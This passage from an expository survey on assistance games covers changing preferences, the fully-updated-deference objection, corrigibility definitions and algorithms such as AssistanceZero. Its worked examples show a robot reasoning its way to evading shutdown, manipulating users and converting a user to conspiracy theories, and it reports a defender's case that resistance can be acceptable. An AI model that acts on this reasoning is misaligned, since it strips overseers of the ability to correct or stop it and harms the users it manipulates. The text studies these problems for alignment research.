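Over ten steps, leaving Bob alone gives a total reward of 100. Showing him conspiracy theories at every step gives −100 at the first step and 100 at each of the other nine, for a total of 800. The optimal assistant therefore turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist, which he doesn't want at the start but is grateful for at the end.

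Carroll and colleagues compared eight rules for deciding whose judgement counts:

| Rule | What it does to Bob | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Score each step by his preferences at that step | Converts him | Rewards making people easier to please |
| Score everything by his final preferences | Converts him | Ignores everything he wanted before |
| Score everything by his initial preferences | Leaves him alone | Can lock in views he would have outgrown |
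| Score by the preferences he would have had without the AI | Leaves him alone | The AI can't help him improve on them |
| Score each step as it comes, but forbid any influence | Leaves him alone | May permit almost nothing |
| Look only one step ahead | Leaves him alone | Still favours clickbait, and plans badly |
| Choose one set of preferences as the right one | Depends on the choice | Someone has to choose |
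| Act only if every possible Bob finds it at least as good as inaction | Leaves him alone | Often permits only inaction |

Using a person's initial preferences can push them away from those preferences, even though it seems like the safe choice. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. An assistant that acts on his initial preferences encourages him to become a poet and keeps him in that life.

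Most of these rules protect Bob, but Carroll and colleagues use a second example to show the problem with simply picking one of them. Diana is on the couch, and an AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. She doesn't want to be nudged, but once she has exercised, she is glad of it and wants the trainer to nudge her in future. The numbers in her case are the same as in Bob's, so any rule that depends only on the mathematics must treat the two alike. A rule that stops the AI from influencing Bob would also stop the trainer from nudging Diana.

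A fuller model could record differences between the cases, such as that Bob's new preferences probably rest on false beliefs and Diana's don't. Carroll and colleagues accept this, but doubt that designers could collect everything relevant for a system that deals with all of life. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) try to add some of the missing structure with a model that tracks a person's beliefs separately from her preferences. It divides the preferences into layers, from passing wants through goals and identity to lasting values. The assistant tries to improve her well-being within limits on how it may change her. One limit caps the conflict it may cause between the layers, and another caps how much she would object in hindsight, judging by her final preferences. Bob the conspiracy theorist has no objection, so the second limit alone would allow his conversion. The proposal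 has to rely on its other limits, such as those against manipulation, and somebody still has to set the level of each.

The game can therefore cover changing preferences, but only after someone answers a moral question that it leaves open, namely how to score a history in which θ changes. Carroll and colleagues proved that for any way of scoring a whole history, including the changes in θ, an ordinary decision problem with one fixed reward has the same optimal policies. This result holds whichever scoring is chosen, so it doesn't settle the moral question. Until that question is answered, "the best response to Bob" has no definite meaning, even for someone who knows everything about how Bob behaves and how he would change. Carroll and colleagues take some comfort from the fact that people manage to help each other acceptably without a theory of how to score such changes.

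### No utility function to find

The most basic objection is that many people have no θ, fixed or changing. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that a person's values may not reduce to a single scale. Their example is a choice between staying in a democratic country, at severe risk of poverty, and moving to one with material security but no political freedom. Someone may prefer neither option without finding them equally good. If the options were exactly equal, a slightly higher salary in one country would make the person prefer it, and for many people it wouldn't. A utility function can't represent this, because it gives each option a number, and two numbers are either equal or one is larger. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite experiments indicating that real people have such gaps in their preferences.

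*The Specification Trap* concludes that if values are like this, the "true utility function" the robot tries to estimate does not exist. In that case, even a universal prior leaves out the truth, because it covers every computable utility function and nothing else.

A modest extension solves part of this problem. Suppose a user's trade-off between paperclips and staples is a range of θ rather than a point, and she prefers one option to another only if it is better throughout the range. If her range runs from 0.3 to 0.4, 90 staples are worth at least 54 to her and 50 of each are worth 50, so the robot has a clear best response. If it runs from 0.3 to 0.7, she has no preference between any two of the robot's three options, and adding a staple to one of them wouldn't change that. The definition then accepts all three and gives the robot no guidance.

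*The Specification Trap* objects that the robot must still act, so it will either weight the values covertly, choose arbitrarily, or ask the user every time, which is impractical at scale. This objection seems weak for office supplies, where choosing arbitrarily among options the user can't rank doesn't obviously wrong her. The robot should leave a decision about emigrating to her, and such decisions are rare enough that asking is practical.

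A different, easier problem arises when the form of the reward is too limited. A reward that depends only on the present state of the world can't express the value of keeping a promise. Designers can fix this by recording promises in the state or by scoring whole histories. But the more kinds of reward they allow, the less the assistant can learn from a person's behaviour, because it becomes harder to rule out the trivial explanation that she wants to do exactly what she does.

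The harder claim is that people construct many of their preferences when they need them, from reasons and values that have no preset weights. Kanwal and Tran review psychological evidence for this. People judge a medical treatment more favourably when they hear how many patients survive than when they hear how many die, though the figures are equivalent. They may rank options differently depending on whether someone asks them to choose, rate or price them. They often value an option more after choosing it, especially if their initial preference was weak. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) likewise criticises current methods of training language models for treating people's preferences as uniform and static.

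Zhi-Xuan and colleagues still see a use for reward functions in narrow tasks. When people buy groceries, plan a trip or solve homework problems, they usually know how they want to trade one thing against another, and a reward for that task alone can describe what they want well. For an assistant that helps someone with everything over many years, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would replace her preferences as the target with a standard of what a good assistant does, negotiated by the people affected. That avoids the need for a θ, but those people would have to decide when an assistant may nudge Diana, and they may disagree about that as much as about anything else.

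An assistance game can treat the effect of wording as noise if the patient has a settled preference about the treatment. If the patient has none, a robot that asks about the treatment is helping to decide what the patient wants. The patient might say yes if the robot mentions survival and no if it mentions deaths, and the game has no θ that would make either answer a mistake.

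## The objection from fully updated deference

A robot in an assistance game defers to the user because she knows something about the reward that it doesn't. Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argued that a capable robot won't keep deferring, because it can learn what she knows and then has no more use for her decisions. If it expects to learn this later, it already has a reason to stop her from switching it off now. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference*, an entry on a website of explanatory articles, sets out the argument. A defender of the approach wrote in 2022 that this argument seemed to be the reason alignment researchers most often gave for doubting it.

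### From uncertainty to resistance

The argument starts from a case in which a robot defers to people as hoped. The robot has three candidate reward functions and thinks each is equally likely to be the true one. It assumes that people know which one is true and will pursue it fairly well. It comes to favour the first candidate and starts work, but then sees its programmers walking towards the off switch. They wouldn't do that if the first candidate were true, so the robot rules it out and considers the other two equally likely. If it carries on, it has to guess between them or compromise, whereas people will pursue the true one if it switches off. The robot therefore wants to be off for much the same reason that the programmers want it off.

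Even this argument for deference holds only under some conditions. If the two remaining candidates for what people want are paperclips and staples, a robot that fills the universe with half of each will probably do better than people would by themselves, so it has no reason to switch off. Deference is more likely when there are many very different candidates, because no compromise then satisfies them all.

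Yudkowsky's objection is that the robot has another option, which is to avoid shutdown, gather evidence and then act. The reasoning runs as follows:

1. The robot maximises a reward function that it is uncertain about.
2. By its own assumptions, what people do is evidence about that function.
3. It can gather the evidence without letting anyone switch it off.
4. Once it has the evidence, it can serve that function better than people can.
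5. It therefore prefers to evade shutdown, learn and act.

None of this would matter if the robot ended up wanting what people want. But suppose it has seen all the evidence *E* that it can reasonably get. Some uncertainty may remain, and the robot averages over it, as it does in the paperclip game once it can learn no more. It then behaves as though it had one fixed reward function:

$$T(o) = \sum_i P(U_i \mid E)\, U_i(o)$$

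Here *o* is an outcome and the $U_i$ are the candidates. (*T* is Arbital's letter for this final target, not the game's transition probabilities.) Yudkowsky thought that for any prior anyone knew how to write down, *T* would probably be very far from what people value. He thought a prior from which human values could be learned might be much simpler to write than the values themselves, but as of 2017, critics had immediately rejected every formal proposal for one.

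The last step of the objection is that a sufficiently intelligent robot resists correction from the start, even while it is still very uncertain. If the programmers can predict that the robot will eventually want to run things without interference, the robot can predict it too. It can't predict which candidate the evidence will favour, or it would favour that candidate already, but it can predict that it will know more and that staying on will let it use that knowledge. The robot also resists changes to its prior, because a different prior would lead it to something other than *T*.

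### The threshold for evading

Suppose the robot has two equally likely candidates left, and the best attainable outcome under each is worth 100. Optimising for the wrong one is worth 0. If the robot stays on, it will learn the right one with probability *p*.

| Robot's choice | Expected reward |
|---|---|
| Compromise between the two | 40 |
| Guess one and optimise for it | 50 |
| Switch off and leave it to people | 60 |
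| Evade shutdown, learn, then act | 100*p* |

The robot switches off if it lacks the last option, even though people will then achieve only 60 of a possible 100. If it has that option, it evades whenever *p* exceeds 0.6, so it defers at *p* = 0.55, while at *p* = 0.9 it expects to gain 30 by resisting. Both robots are equally uncertain when they decide, with even odds on two candidates, and differ only in what they expect to learn.

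A related forum post, *utility uncertainty vs expected information gain*, argues that uncertainty about its reward makes a robot careful only if the robot expects to learn more. People tend to attribute the caution to uncertainty, but according to the post they have expected information in mind, and the amount an agent expects to learn falls towards zero fairly quickly. In the example, the prospect of learning makes the robot slower to commit to one candidate, which is welcome, but also harder to switch off.

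So far, we have assumed that one of the two candidates is true. Now suppose that people value something else entirely, to which the robot gave no probability. The robot settles on whichever candidate fits their behaviour better, and the best outcome by that candidate is worth 5 to them. They could have had 60 without the robot. At *p* = 0.55 the robot defers and they get the 60. At *p* = 0.7 it evades, expecting 70, and they get 5. At *p* = 0.95 it expects 95, and they still get 5. A robot that is better at learning becomes more confident and more strongly prefers to stay on, but people gain nothing, because it is only learning which of two wrong candidates fits better.

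Scott Alexander gave a blunter version in *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), on his blog Astral Codex Ten. In his example, an AI wants to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour, which it thinks is probably blue. People beg it to let them switch it off, arguing that otherwise it will never be sure of the colour. It asks them what the colour is, they say red, and it kills them all and makes red paperclips.

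### Hiding the answer from the robot

If the robot resists because it expects to learn, designers might try to build one that believes it can't learn. This robot would be unsure which of two reward functions is true and convinced that it could never learn the answer from any observation. Arbital concludes that this change would also remove the robot's reason to defer.

The robot in the example defers because it expects people to do one thing if the first candidate is true and another if the second is. It can therefore learn which is true by watching what they do. If it expected them to act the same way in both cases, it would learn nothing by watching, but it would also gain nothing by deferring. Suppose their action is worth 60 under either candidate. The robot could take the same action and get 60, and it could probably find something better. That contradicts the assumption that its best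 compromise is worth only 40, unless people can do something the robot can't.

A third possibility is that the true reward has no connection with human behaviour. The robot then learns nothing about the reward from people, and has no reason to think they would serve it. It gathers whatever evidence it can find elsewhere and chooses the action with the highest average reward across the possibilities it still considers, weighted by their probability.

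### Whether resistance would be a mistake

The defender who wrote in 2022 disputed the assumption that the robot's prior omits the true reward function. Anyone who advocates reward uncertainty would agree that the prior must give the true function some probability, and a prior that doesn't is a separate problem from deference. If the prior includes it, what matters is whether the robot is right that a shutdown would be bad for people. If it is right, they should want it to resist. In the example with *p* = 0.95, evading shutdown brings them 95 on average instead of 60. If it is wrong, the problem is the robot's mistake, and more capable robots should make fewer mistakes.

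A reader of that post replied that capability removes only some mistakes. A better reasoner has more accurate beliefs about the world, but the prior partly determines what counts as a mistake about the reward. The robot that pursues paperclips in the right colour hasn't miscalculated anything. The reader added that designers who knew how to write a prior that leads to the right target wouldn't need an off switch. This seems right, and it means the two sides disagree less than they appear to. Both think that a robot with a bad enough prior will resist correction and do harm, but they differ over whether to call this a bad prior, as the defender does, or a failure of the off switch, as Yudkowsky does.

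Shah accepts the resistance, arguing that if a toddler in a fit of anger wishes its parents were dead, parents who were perfectly aligned with the toddler would not kill themselves, because that would obviously be bad for the toddler. He also answered the worry that an assistant which has finished learning is just an optimiser with a fixed reward. People fear fixed rewards because they expect to get them wrong, he argued, but an assistant would spend a long time getting its reward right. If it had billions of years to optimise the universe, it would be worth spending a thousand of them to learn a single bit about the reward, provided the bit had more than a one-in-a-million chance of doubling the result.

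The arithmetic works for a billion years. A delay of a thousand years is a millionth of that time, so it loses about a millionth of the total reward, and a one-in-a-million chance of doubling the total makes up for the loss. With several billion years, an even smaller chance would be enough. But the calculation assumes that reward builds up evenly and that the robot doesn't discount the future. With a discount of just 0.1% a year, the same delay loses 63% of the total, and even a certain doubling wouldn't make up for that. Shah's robot also has to stay switched on for those thousand years, so its patience is a good reason to expect that it won't act rashly, but not that it will let anyone switch it off.

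Shah made an exception for misspecification, which waiting longer does not fix. The robot's prior may prevent it from learning the information it needs.

### Christiano's and Russell's positions

Christiano thinks the objection defeats one particular hope, that a robot's uncertainty about values would let designers avoid the problem of learning those values correctly. Uncertainty doesn't make a robot correctable once it has taken in all the evidence, so designers still need a way of learning values that gives the right answer in the limit of unlimited data. Many researchers expect that to be very hard, and they became interested in corrigibility because it might make solving the problem unnecessary.

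Christiano reported a conversation in which Russell seemed to accept that inferring people's goals may be hard in the limit, but hoped that cognitive science could keep up with AI. At every stage, the best available prior would then be good enough for the AIs that exist at that point. Christiano found this mostly plausible if the method only has to work for a short period, or if AI does much of the cognitive science. He also thought that a system might learn corrigibility from people, as one of the things they want from it in the near term, in which case updated deference might not be much of a problem.

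Russell replied to the objection in an exchange with Yudkowsky that Astral Codex Ten published. He thought that MIRI had misunderstood the proposal. He argued that an AI could become certain of a terrible reward function only if its designers had given every better one a probability of zero, and that a small error would be tolerable. If the AI's target gave people 99.9% of the value they would get from the true one, they would still do far better than by their own efforts. In the worked example, people gain from the robot's resistance whenever its target is worth more than 60 to them, so they would gain from it if the target were worth 99.9.

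Alexander had written that the argument applies even to a reward function that is 0.1% different from the true one. His figure measures the error in the reward function, while Russell's 0.1% is the value people lose at the end. A small error in the function can still cause people to lose almost everything. For example, a list of a thousand things people need is 99.9% complete if it leaves out only oxygen, but an optimiser following that list will remove the oxygen if it can use it for something else.

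Yudkowsky answered that the AI can stop exploring without becoming certain, because it stops when more evidence is no longer worth gathering. He expected that the average of its remaining candidates for human values would by then be so far from the real ones that maximising it would destroy everything people care about. Russell had also objected that designers make real progress when they replace a list of values with a method for learning them, just as a proven algorithm for square roots is better than a guess. Yudkowsky agreed about the progress, but said it doesn't help anyone switch the AI off. Alexander didn't take a side. He thought their disagreement depended on whether the AI could end up with a wrong model of human values that nothing could correct.

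### What the robot makes of being stopped

Russell's remaining reply used the off-switch theorem, which favours proposing an action and waiting over doing it immediately. "Do nothing and keep observing" is also an action, so the robot should announce it and let people decide, unless it is certain of their answer. Russell saw no problem if observing is guaranteed to be harmless, but if it might do harm, for example because the robot is blocking a railway line, the robot can't be certain that people will agree, so it should ask.

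But in Yudkowsky's story the programmers have already answered by walking towards the switch. The robot's response depends on whether it treats this as information or as an error. Suppose it thinks there is a small chance that its learning is broken and will always lead to the wrong candidate, while a working robot always learns the right one. Suppose also that people try to switch off 95% of broken robots and 5% of working ones. A robot that starts with a 10% chance of being broken will raise it to 68% when it sees them coming. Evading is then worth only 32 by its estimate, so it switches off. If it starts at 1%, the chance rises only to 16%, evading is worth 84, and it resists. It switches off only if the starting probability is above about 3.4%.

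The difficulty with this solution, according to Arbital, is that a robot that learns it is broken will normally correct its beliefs and then trust the corrected ones. To make it switch off, designers would need it to believe that its reasoning about the reward will go wrong however often it corrects itself, and that people will do better. Arbital compares this with a puzzle called Death in Damascus, in which someone must either stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, and Death, who predicts people extremely well, has announced that whichever they choose will be wrong. The robot would have to think about its own values in the same way, except that switching off would not be a wrong choice. Arbital offers this as a direction for research and doesn't claim that it works.

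Another participant in the forum debates argued that endless deference is an unreasonable demand, because it asks a rational agent to let people change its mind forever without ever concluding that they are confused or lying. On this view, a good Bayesian agent lets people correct it as much as they could reasonably need. If people are plainly frightened and keep trying to stop the agent, and it had given that a one-in-a-billion chance, it should suspect that it has left something out and look for new hypotheses.

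A sensible person would suspect that the list was wrong, but a robot that only applies Bayes' rule to a fixed list would conclude that it had witnessed a one-in-a-billion event. To suspect the list, the robot must already give some probability to "none of the above", and one in a million is enough here. If people's fear is just what one would expect when the list is wrong, the odds that something is missing become about a thousand to one. The robot is then almost certain that its list is wrong but doesn't know what to put in its place, so leaving matters to people looks much better. This is probably the most promising answer to Yudkowsky within the assistance game, though nobody has shown how to give "none of the above" a definite meaning in a real system.

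### Aligned but not corrigible

The objection can be a claim about engineering or a claim about the definition of alignment, and it does much better as the first.

As engineering, it concerns what happens if the designers get something wrong. Suppose they believe with probability *r* that the robot's final target is good. A good robot is worth 100 to people, a bad one that they can't stop is worth 5, and shutdown is worth 60. If the robot can be stopped, people always stop a bad one, but they also stop one good robot in ten by mistake. The off switch then saves 55 in the bad cases and wastes 40 in a tenth of the good ones, so it is worth having if

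$$55(1 - r) > 4r$$

which holds as long as *r* is below about 93%. If an unstoppable bad robot costs people 10,000 instead of giving them 5, the switch is worth having until *r* reaches 99.96%. Few designers could honestly claim to be that sure. *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important*, which defends MIRI's pessimism, points out that safeguards matter most when an AI isn't fully aligned, which is when it has an incentive to work against them. A robot that resists whenever its own calculation favours resistance gives up the switch in just those cases. Shah agreed in discussion that this makes the margin for error narrower.

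Whether the objection succeeds depends on which kind of optimal play the definition requires. The robot with the missing reward function plays optimally given its own beliefs, so it is one more reason not to define alignment as optimal play by the robot's own beliefs. But its play is far from the best response to its actual users, who get 5 when they could have had 60. If alignment is defined as the best response, this robot is not aligned, and the objection provides no counterexample.

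The remaining case is a robot that has the right prior, learns what people want and then won't let them switch it off. It serves them as well as any robot could. A commenter on *utility uncertainty vs expected information gain* says that such a system "would be aligned but not corrigible", and that maximising expected utility would be fine if the other problems with the approach went away. Someone who thinks alignment means good results for the user can accept this, but someone who thinks an aligned assistant must accept correction will reject optimal play as a definition, however accurate the robot's beliefs are. They agree about everything the robot does, so the example can't be used to settle their disagreement.

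### Corrigibility as a requirement of its own

*Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) tries to state exactly what it means for an assistant to accept correction. It defines a property called *shutdown instructability*, which has three conditions. The system must be *obedient*, shutting down itself and any other systems it has created whenever the user tells it to. It must keep the user *vigilant*, meaning that she asks for a shutdown whenever she would expect it to be better than carrying on. And it must be *cautious*, so that shutting it down leaves her, on average, no worse off than some neutral level. Without the last condition, a system could obey every order and still escape shutdown by making itself so indispensable that no sensible user would shut it down.

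A system that meets all three conditions leaves the user at or above the neutral level on average. She tells it to stop whenever carrying on would be worse, and it obeys, so she does at least as well as if it had always stopped. Caution guarantees that always stopping would have been acceptable.

Carey and Everitt contrast this with *shutdown alignment*, under which the system shuts down whenever it should, whatever anyone tells it. They put the assistance game in this category. Their example is a chatbot that some users like talking to and others don't. One version does what its user asks without manipulating her. Another manipulates her into asking for the opposite of what she wants, then does the opposite of what she asks. The second version shuts down exactly when it should, so it is shutdown aligned, but nobody would say its user is in control. If she came to care only about being obeyed,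 the first version would suit her, while the second would leave her worse off than having no chatbot.

They also built a case in which an assistance-game robot behaves in much this way. A user wants one of three things, and the robot can manipulate her, which garbles her request but can bring a little extra reward. Two models of the user disagree about how the request gets garbled. If the robot finds one model more likely, its optimal policy is to manipulate her and decode the request according to that model. This earns more than 2/3 if the model is right but −2/3 if it is wrong, which is worse than the 0 from switching off. A robot that does not manipulate her and does as she asks earns 2/3 under either model, so the optimal robot gives up a certain 2/3 for a small expected gain.

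Vigilance and caution both refer to what the user really values. Carey and Everitt propose an algorithm that maximises any reward subject to their three conditions, but they acknowledge that designers who knew the user's values well enough to run it could simply maximise those values. They suggest approximations that need less knowledge, such as having AI advisers debate a plan in front of the user, or penalising effects that are hard to reverse. Their definition also permits some manipulation. A system could cure cancer while manipulating people into giving it more computing power, as long as those people were still better off on balance.

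Nayebi, whose assistant puts waiting for the user above everything else, starts from an older list of five requirements for a corrigible system: it shuts down when asked, doesn't prevent its own shutdown, doesn't cause it, builds only successors that also accept shutdown, and otherwise pursues its ordinary goal. Nayebi proves that no single reward can secure all five in every setting where the system can tamper with its own reward and some catastrophes score as good. The proof concerns faulty rewards, so it doesn't show that a correct one would fail.

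The ranked scores can contain some error. In a single round, the chance that the assistant acts without permission, lies or does something irreversible is at most a constant times the total error in its scores and planning. The constant shrinks as the gaps between the priorities grow. If the three relevant gaps are 10 each and the total error is 0.1, the chance is at most 3%. But the error in the scores has to be small in every possible situation, including those unlike anything in training, and machine learning doesn't normally ensure that. The guarantee that people will benefit also depends on the user being vigilant. Over many rounds, this guarantee becomes very weak, because it applies only if the assistant's worst expected result in any round is as good as the best possible result of a single round.

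*Corrigibility Transformation*, a 2026 conference paper, changes the goal instead of adding others above it. The paper has the system predict how much reward each action would bring if the system could freely block all changes to its goal. The system then chooses the action with the highest prediction, without planning further ahead. It gains nothing by actually blocking a change, because the predictions already assume that no change will happen. In the worked example, the robot would see no advantage in evading the programmers, and would prefer not to if evading took any effort. The paper proves that goals of this kind perform as well as any corrigible goal can. They allow people to correct a bad target, but people still have to notice that it is bad.

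Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, went further and proposed making corrigibility the system's only goal. Potham and Harms (2025), in *Corrigibility as a Singular Target*, describe AI models whose overriding goal is to empower particular people to guide, correct and control them. Harms (2024), in *0. CAST*, argued that obedience, openness and willingness to be shut down all come from one fairly simple property, which a system might learn more easily than the whole of human values. Any additional goal gives the system a reason to resist correction. Unlike Yudkowsky's robot, which defends its errors, a nearly corrigible system might also help its makers fix its flaws, so that small errors shrink over time.

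Harms also tried to write the property down as a formula, and the attempt failed in an instructive way. The system was to maximise people's power to get what they want, which Harms measured roughly as

$$\mathbb{E}_{v,\,v'}\big[\,v(f(v', v)) - v(f(v', v'))\,\big]$$

Here *f*(*v′*, *v*) is what the AI brings about for a person who has values *v′* but acts as though she had values *v*, and the formula draws both sets of values at random. Suppose the only possible values are a love of paperclips and a love of staples, and 90 of the item a person loves are worth 90 to her. An AI that always makes the item she acts as though she loves scores 45. Another AI does the same when her actions and values differ, but when they agree it makes something that everyone rates at −100. It scores 95. When her actions and values agree, the terms of the formula cancel, so the harm doesn't lower the AI's score,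 and in the other cases the minus sign raises it. Real people's actions mostly agree with their values, so an AI that maximised this formula would do serious harm in most cases.

In November 2025, Harms withdrew the formula and some of the optimism that small errors would shrink, but still considers corrigibility a better target than human values. The idea remains mostly theoretical. Harms said in an October 2025 interview with Wilbin that essentially no empirical work had followed, with no benchmarks or training runs to test it. Harms also warns that a system whose only goal is to obey its overseers is extremely easy to misuse, so the outcome depends on who the overseers are.

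## Computing, learning and recognising optimal play

Defining alignment as optimal play is of little practical use unless people can work out what optimal play is and how far a given assistant falls short of it. Researchers can solve small assistance games exactly, and they have trained an assistant for one very large game. They have made less progress in training a system whose only goal is corrigibility.

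### A cheaper way to plan

The coordinator from the single-planner method has to choose a rule that specifies the user's action for every possible θ. With four user actions and ten recipes, there are over a million such rules at each step. Malik and colleagues noticed that the planner can skip nearly all of them. It works backwards from the end of the game, so at each step it already has the robot's later response to anything the user might do. Because the user knows θ and sees the state of the world, the planner can calculate what each of her actions is worth to her and assume she takes the best one.

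The hand solution of the paperclip game used the same idea. Given the robot's three responses, a user only had to compare 92(1 − θ), 51 and 92θ. If θ could take eleven values, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, there would be 3¹¹ = 177,147 possible rules for the user, but finding the best one requires computing only 33 numbers, three for each value of θ.

In a longer game, a robot plan σ consists of an action $a^R$ now and a further plan $v(a^H)$ for each action the user might take. If the reward depends only on the state and θ, the plan's value is

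$$\alpha_\sigma(s,\theta) = R(s;\theta) + \gamma \max_{a^H} \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s, a^H, a^R)\, \alpha_{v(a^H)}(s',\theta)$$

The robot picks the plan with the highest average value under its belief about θ. Malik and colleagues proved that this still finds the team optimum and reduces the computation at each step by a factor equal to the number of rules. In a kitchen problem with two ingredients and three recipes, computing time fell from 395 seconds to 0.11 seconds. With four recipes, the old method ran out of memory, while the new one took 0.16 seconds.

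The new method can also plan for users who make mistakes, by replacing the maximum in the formula with an average over what the user might do. This requires that her choices depend on what each action is worth to her. A user who acts from habit doesn't meet this condition, but she is easier to plan for because the planner can treat her as part of the environment, as Fern and colleagues did.

A robot that follows an exact solution to the game can still fail if its user doesn't behave as the solution assumes. Malik and colleagues paired several kinds of simulated user with robots that expected to be taught, in a kitchen with three ingredients and four recipes. Users who taught the robot got the right dish more than 90% of the time, even when their behaviour was noisy. Users who cooked as if alone got it about 70% of the time if they were otherwise rational, and about 40% if they weren't. A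 very preliminary pilot study suggested that real people do teach a robot they are working with.

### Games solved in one round

Planning over beliefs takes a lot of computation because the robot may stay uncertain for a long time. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* identifies games where the user's next action removes all of the robot's uncertainty about θ. After that, the robot faces the same problem as if it had known θ from the start.

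The method begins with a user who acts as if alone and a literal robot that interprets her actions that way. It then works out how a second user would act to get the best response from the literal robot, and how a second robot should respond to her. The resulting pair of policies isn't optimal in general, but *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* proves that it is under two conditions, given perfectly rational players. No action can be among the second user's best for two different values of θ, and signalling must not reduce the reward, so that the pair gets as much as if the robot already knew θ. Checking these conditions takes time proportional to the number of goals times the number of actions for each player.

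In the paper's example, a user and a robot are building a shape out of four blocks. They have placed two, one on top of the other, and each will now add one more. The user wants either a wide shape, which needs both new blocks at the side, or a tall one, which needs one at the side and one on top. Each correct block earns 1 point and each wrong block loses 1.

Suppose the robot starts out 20% sure that the user wants the wide shape. Someone working alone would always start at the side if she wanted the wide shape, and half the time if she wanted the tall one. If the user puts a block at the side, the literal robot's probability for the wide shape therefore rises only to a third, so the robot puts its own block on top. If she puts her block on top, the robot puts its block at the side. They build the tall shape either way, so a user who wants the wide one cannot get it. The same happens whenever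 the robot's initial probability for the wide shape is below a third, however rational it assumes she is.

The second user starts on top if she wants the tall shape, which doesn't reduce her reward because either order works. A robot that expects this can infer what she wants after one block, whatever its prior, and everyone gets the full reward of 2.

The new robot depends heavily on users following the code. If 20% of users want the wide shape, it averages 2 with users who know the code, compared with 1.6 for the literal robot. But with users who act as if alone, it mistakes half of those who want the tall shape for people who want the wide one, and its average falls to 1.2. Milli and Dragan had warned about such mistakes. The paper replies that such a robot responds more to what users do, and so gives them more control over the result even if its model of them is wrong. Users who know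 the code do have more control, but those who don't may get the wrong shape.

Many games don't meet the conditions. The paperclip game fails both, because θ has far more possible values than the user has actions, and because a user with θ = 0.49 gives up 0.02 to send her signal.

### Learning from rewards alone

So far the robot has needed a prior and a model of the human, but Ananthakrishnan and colleagues designed an assistant that starts with neither. It is given only the set of actions it can take, and it observes the user's action and the resulting reward in every round.

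They measure success by *assistance regret*, which compares what the pair earned over *T* rounds with what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned:

$$\text{Regret}_\alpha = \alpha \max_{\pi^H,\,\pi^R} \sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t(\pi^H, \pi^R) \;-\; \sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t(\pi^H_t, \pi^R_t)$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward in round *t*, between 0 and 1. Setting α to 1 compares the pair with the best possible result. If a standard assumption in complexity theory holds, no fast algorithm can guarantee more than 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of that result, so α is set to 1 − 1/e.

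Their algorithms keep total regret over $T$ rounds from growing faster than roughly $T^{3/4}$. The rate improves to roughly $\sqrt{T}$, the best possible, if the players agree beforehand on a code that the user can use to communicate a new policy to the assistant through a series of actions. In both cases the average regret per round shrinks towards zero. Halving the guaranteed average takes sixteen times as many rounds at the first rate and four times as many at the second.

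These guarantees require a lot of the user, who must also run an algorithm. It computes a good joint plan from all her past preferences, and she then follows her half of the plan while the assistant learns its half. The assistant must also observe the true reward, whereas most real assistants see only whether the user seems pleased. An assistant that learned from approval instead could become very good at winning approval rather than at increasing the true reward.

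The guarantees also assume that any changes in the user's preferences don't depend on what the players do. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that learning can fail without this assumption. Suppose a user might want any of three dishes but has only two signals. A fixed code for the two dishes she wants most often would be right at least two-thirds of the time. But the players choose their policies separately, and an opponent who controls what she wants and knows the probabilities they use can always pick a dish that they will get right at most half the time. They fall short of the fixed code by at least a sixth of a point per round on average, however long they play. With one more dish than signals, the shortfall approaches half a point as the number of signals grows.

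Few people's preferences change in ways that consistently thwart their assistant, though someone who tires of each dish as soon as the assistant learns to make it would come fairly close. The assumption also rules out users like Bob, whose preferences change because of what the assistant shows him.

### Regret as a grade

Average regret could serve as a graded score, so that the definition doesn't class every slightly suboptimal assistant as misaligned. Regret should be measured against the full optimum (α = 1), because with α = 0.63 an assistant could have no regret while earning only 63% of the possible reward.

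Assistance regret also includes losses caused by the user. In the paperclip game, when everyone who prefers staples makes one of each item out of habit, the best possible robot averages 68.75, while the team optimum is worth 69.27. Even this robot therefore has an unavoidable regret of about half a point per game. It would be fairer to compare a robot with the best response to the actual user, which is the best robot policy for the users it had.

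Like any average score, regret can also hide a rare disaster. Suppose two assistants each tidy someone's computer every day for 10,000 days, and a perfect day is worth 1. The first leaves a junk file behind each day, which makes each day worth 0.99. The second is perfect except on one day, worth 0, when it permanently deletes all the family photographs. The first has an average regret of 0.01 per day and the second 0.0001, so the assistant that deleted the photographs looks a hundred times better.

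One could object that these numbers make losing the photographs no worse than a hundred days with a junk file. If losing them is as bad as a million such days, each day with a junk file should add only 0.000001 to regret. The first assistant's total regret is then 0.01, and the assistants are ranked correctly. But a guarantee that total regret grows like $\sqrt{T}$ then does little to rule out disasters. Ignoring constants, it allows a total of 100 over 10,000 days, which is enough for the photographs to be lost a hundred times with an average regret of 0.01 per day.

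An assistant with no prior may have to delete something precious to learn that it shouldn't. This is a good reason to have a prior, even though priors can be wrong. A grade based on regret would also need a separate limit on how bad a single outcome may be.

### Building houses in Minecraft

The largest assistance game with a trained assistant is the Minecraft game in *AssistanceZero*, where the assistant helps a player build a house whose design it can't see. The building space is 11 by 10 by 10 blocks, and each position can hold one of ten kinds of block, counting air. This gives over 20,000 possible actions, although most are unavailable at any one moment. Both players gain a point when a block is placed or broken correctly and lose a point when it is done incorrectly.

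Laidlaw and colleagues first tried proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning method that improves a neural network by trial and error. The trained assistant could build a house when it could see the plan, but it hardly helped when only the player could. Without the plan, an assistant usually guesses wrong, so early in training it mainly learns to do nothing.

They also tried rewarding the assistant only for the blocks it placed itself. This helped a little, but they warn that it no longer solves the assistance game and could be dangerous. An assistant rewarded this way may have a reason to stop the player from placing blocks, so that it can place them.

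Their own algorithm, also called AssistanceZero, separates working out what the player wants from deciding what to do. It extends AlphaZero, the game-playing program, which looks ahead by simulating possible moves. To do that here, the assistant has to predict both the rewards and the player's next moves. Its network therefore estimates which block belongs in each position and what the player will do next, as well as suggesting actions and estimating how well the game will go. The results below come from 1,000 test games with a simulated player:

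| Assistant | House completed | Player's building actions | Share of house built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| PPO, first version | 71.6% | 203 | 0% |
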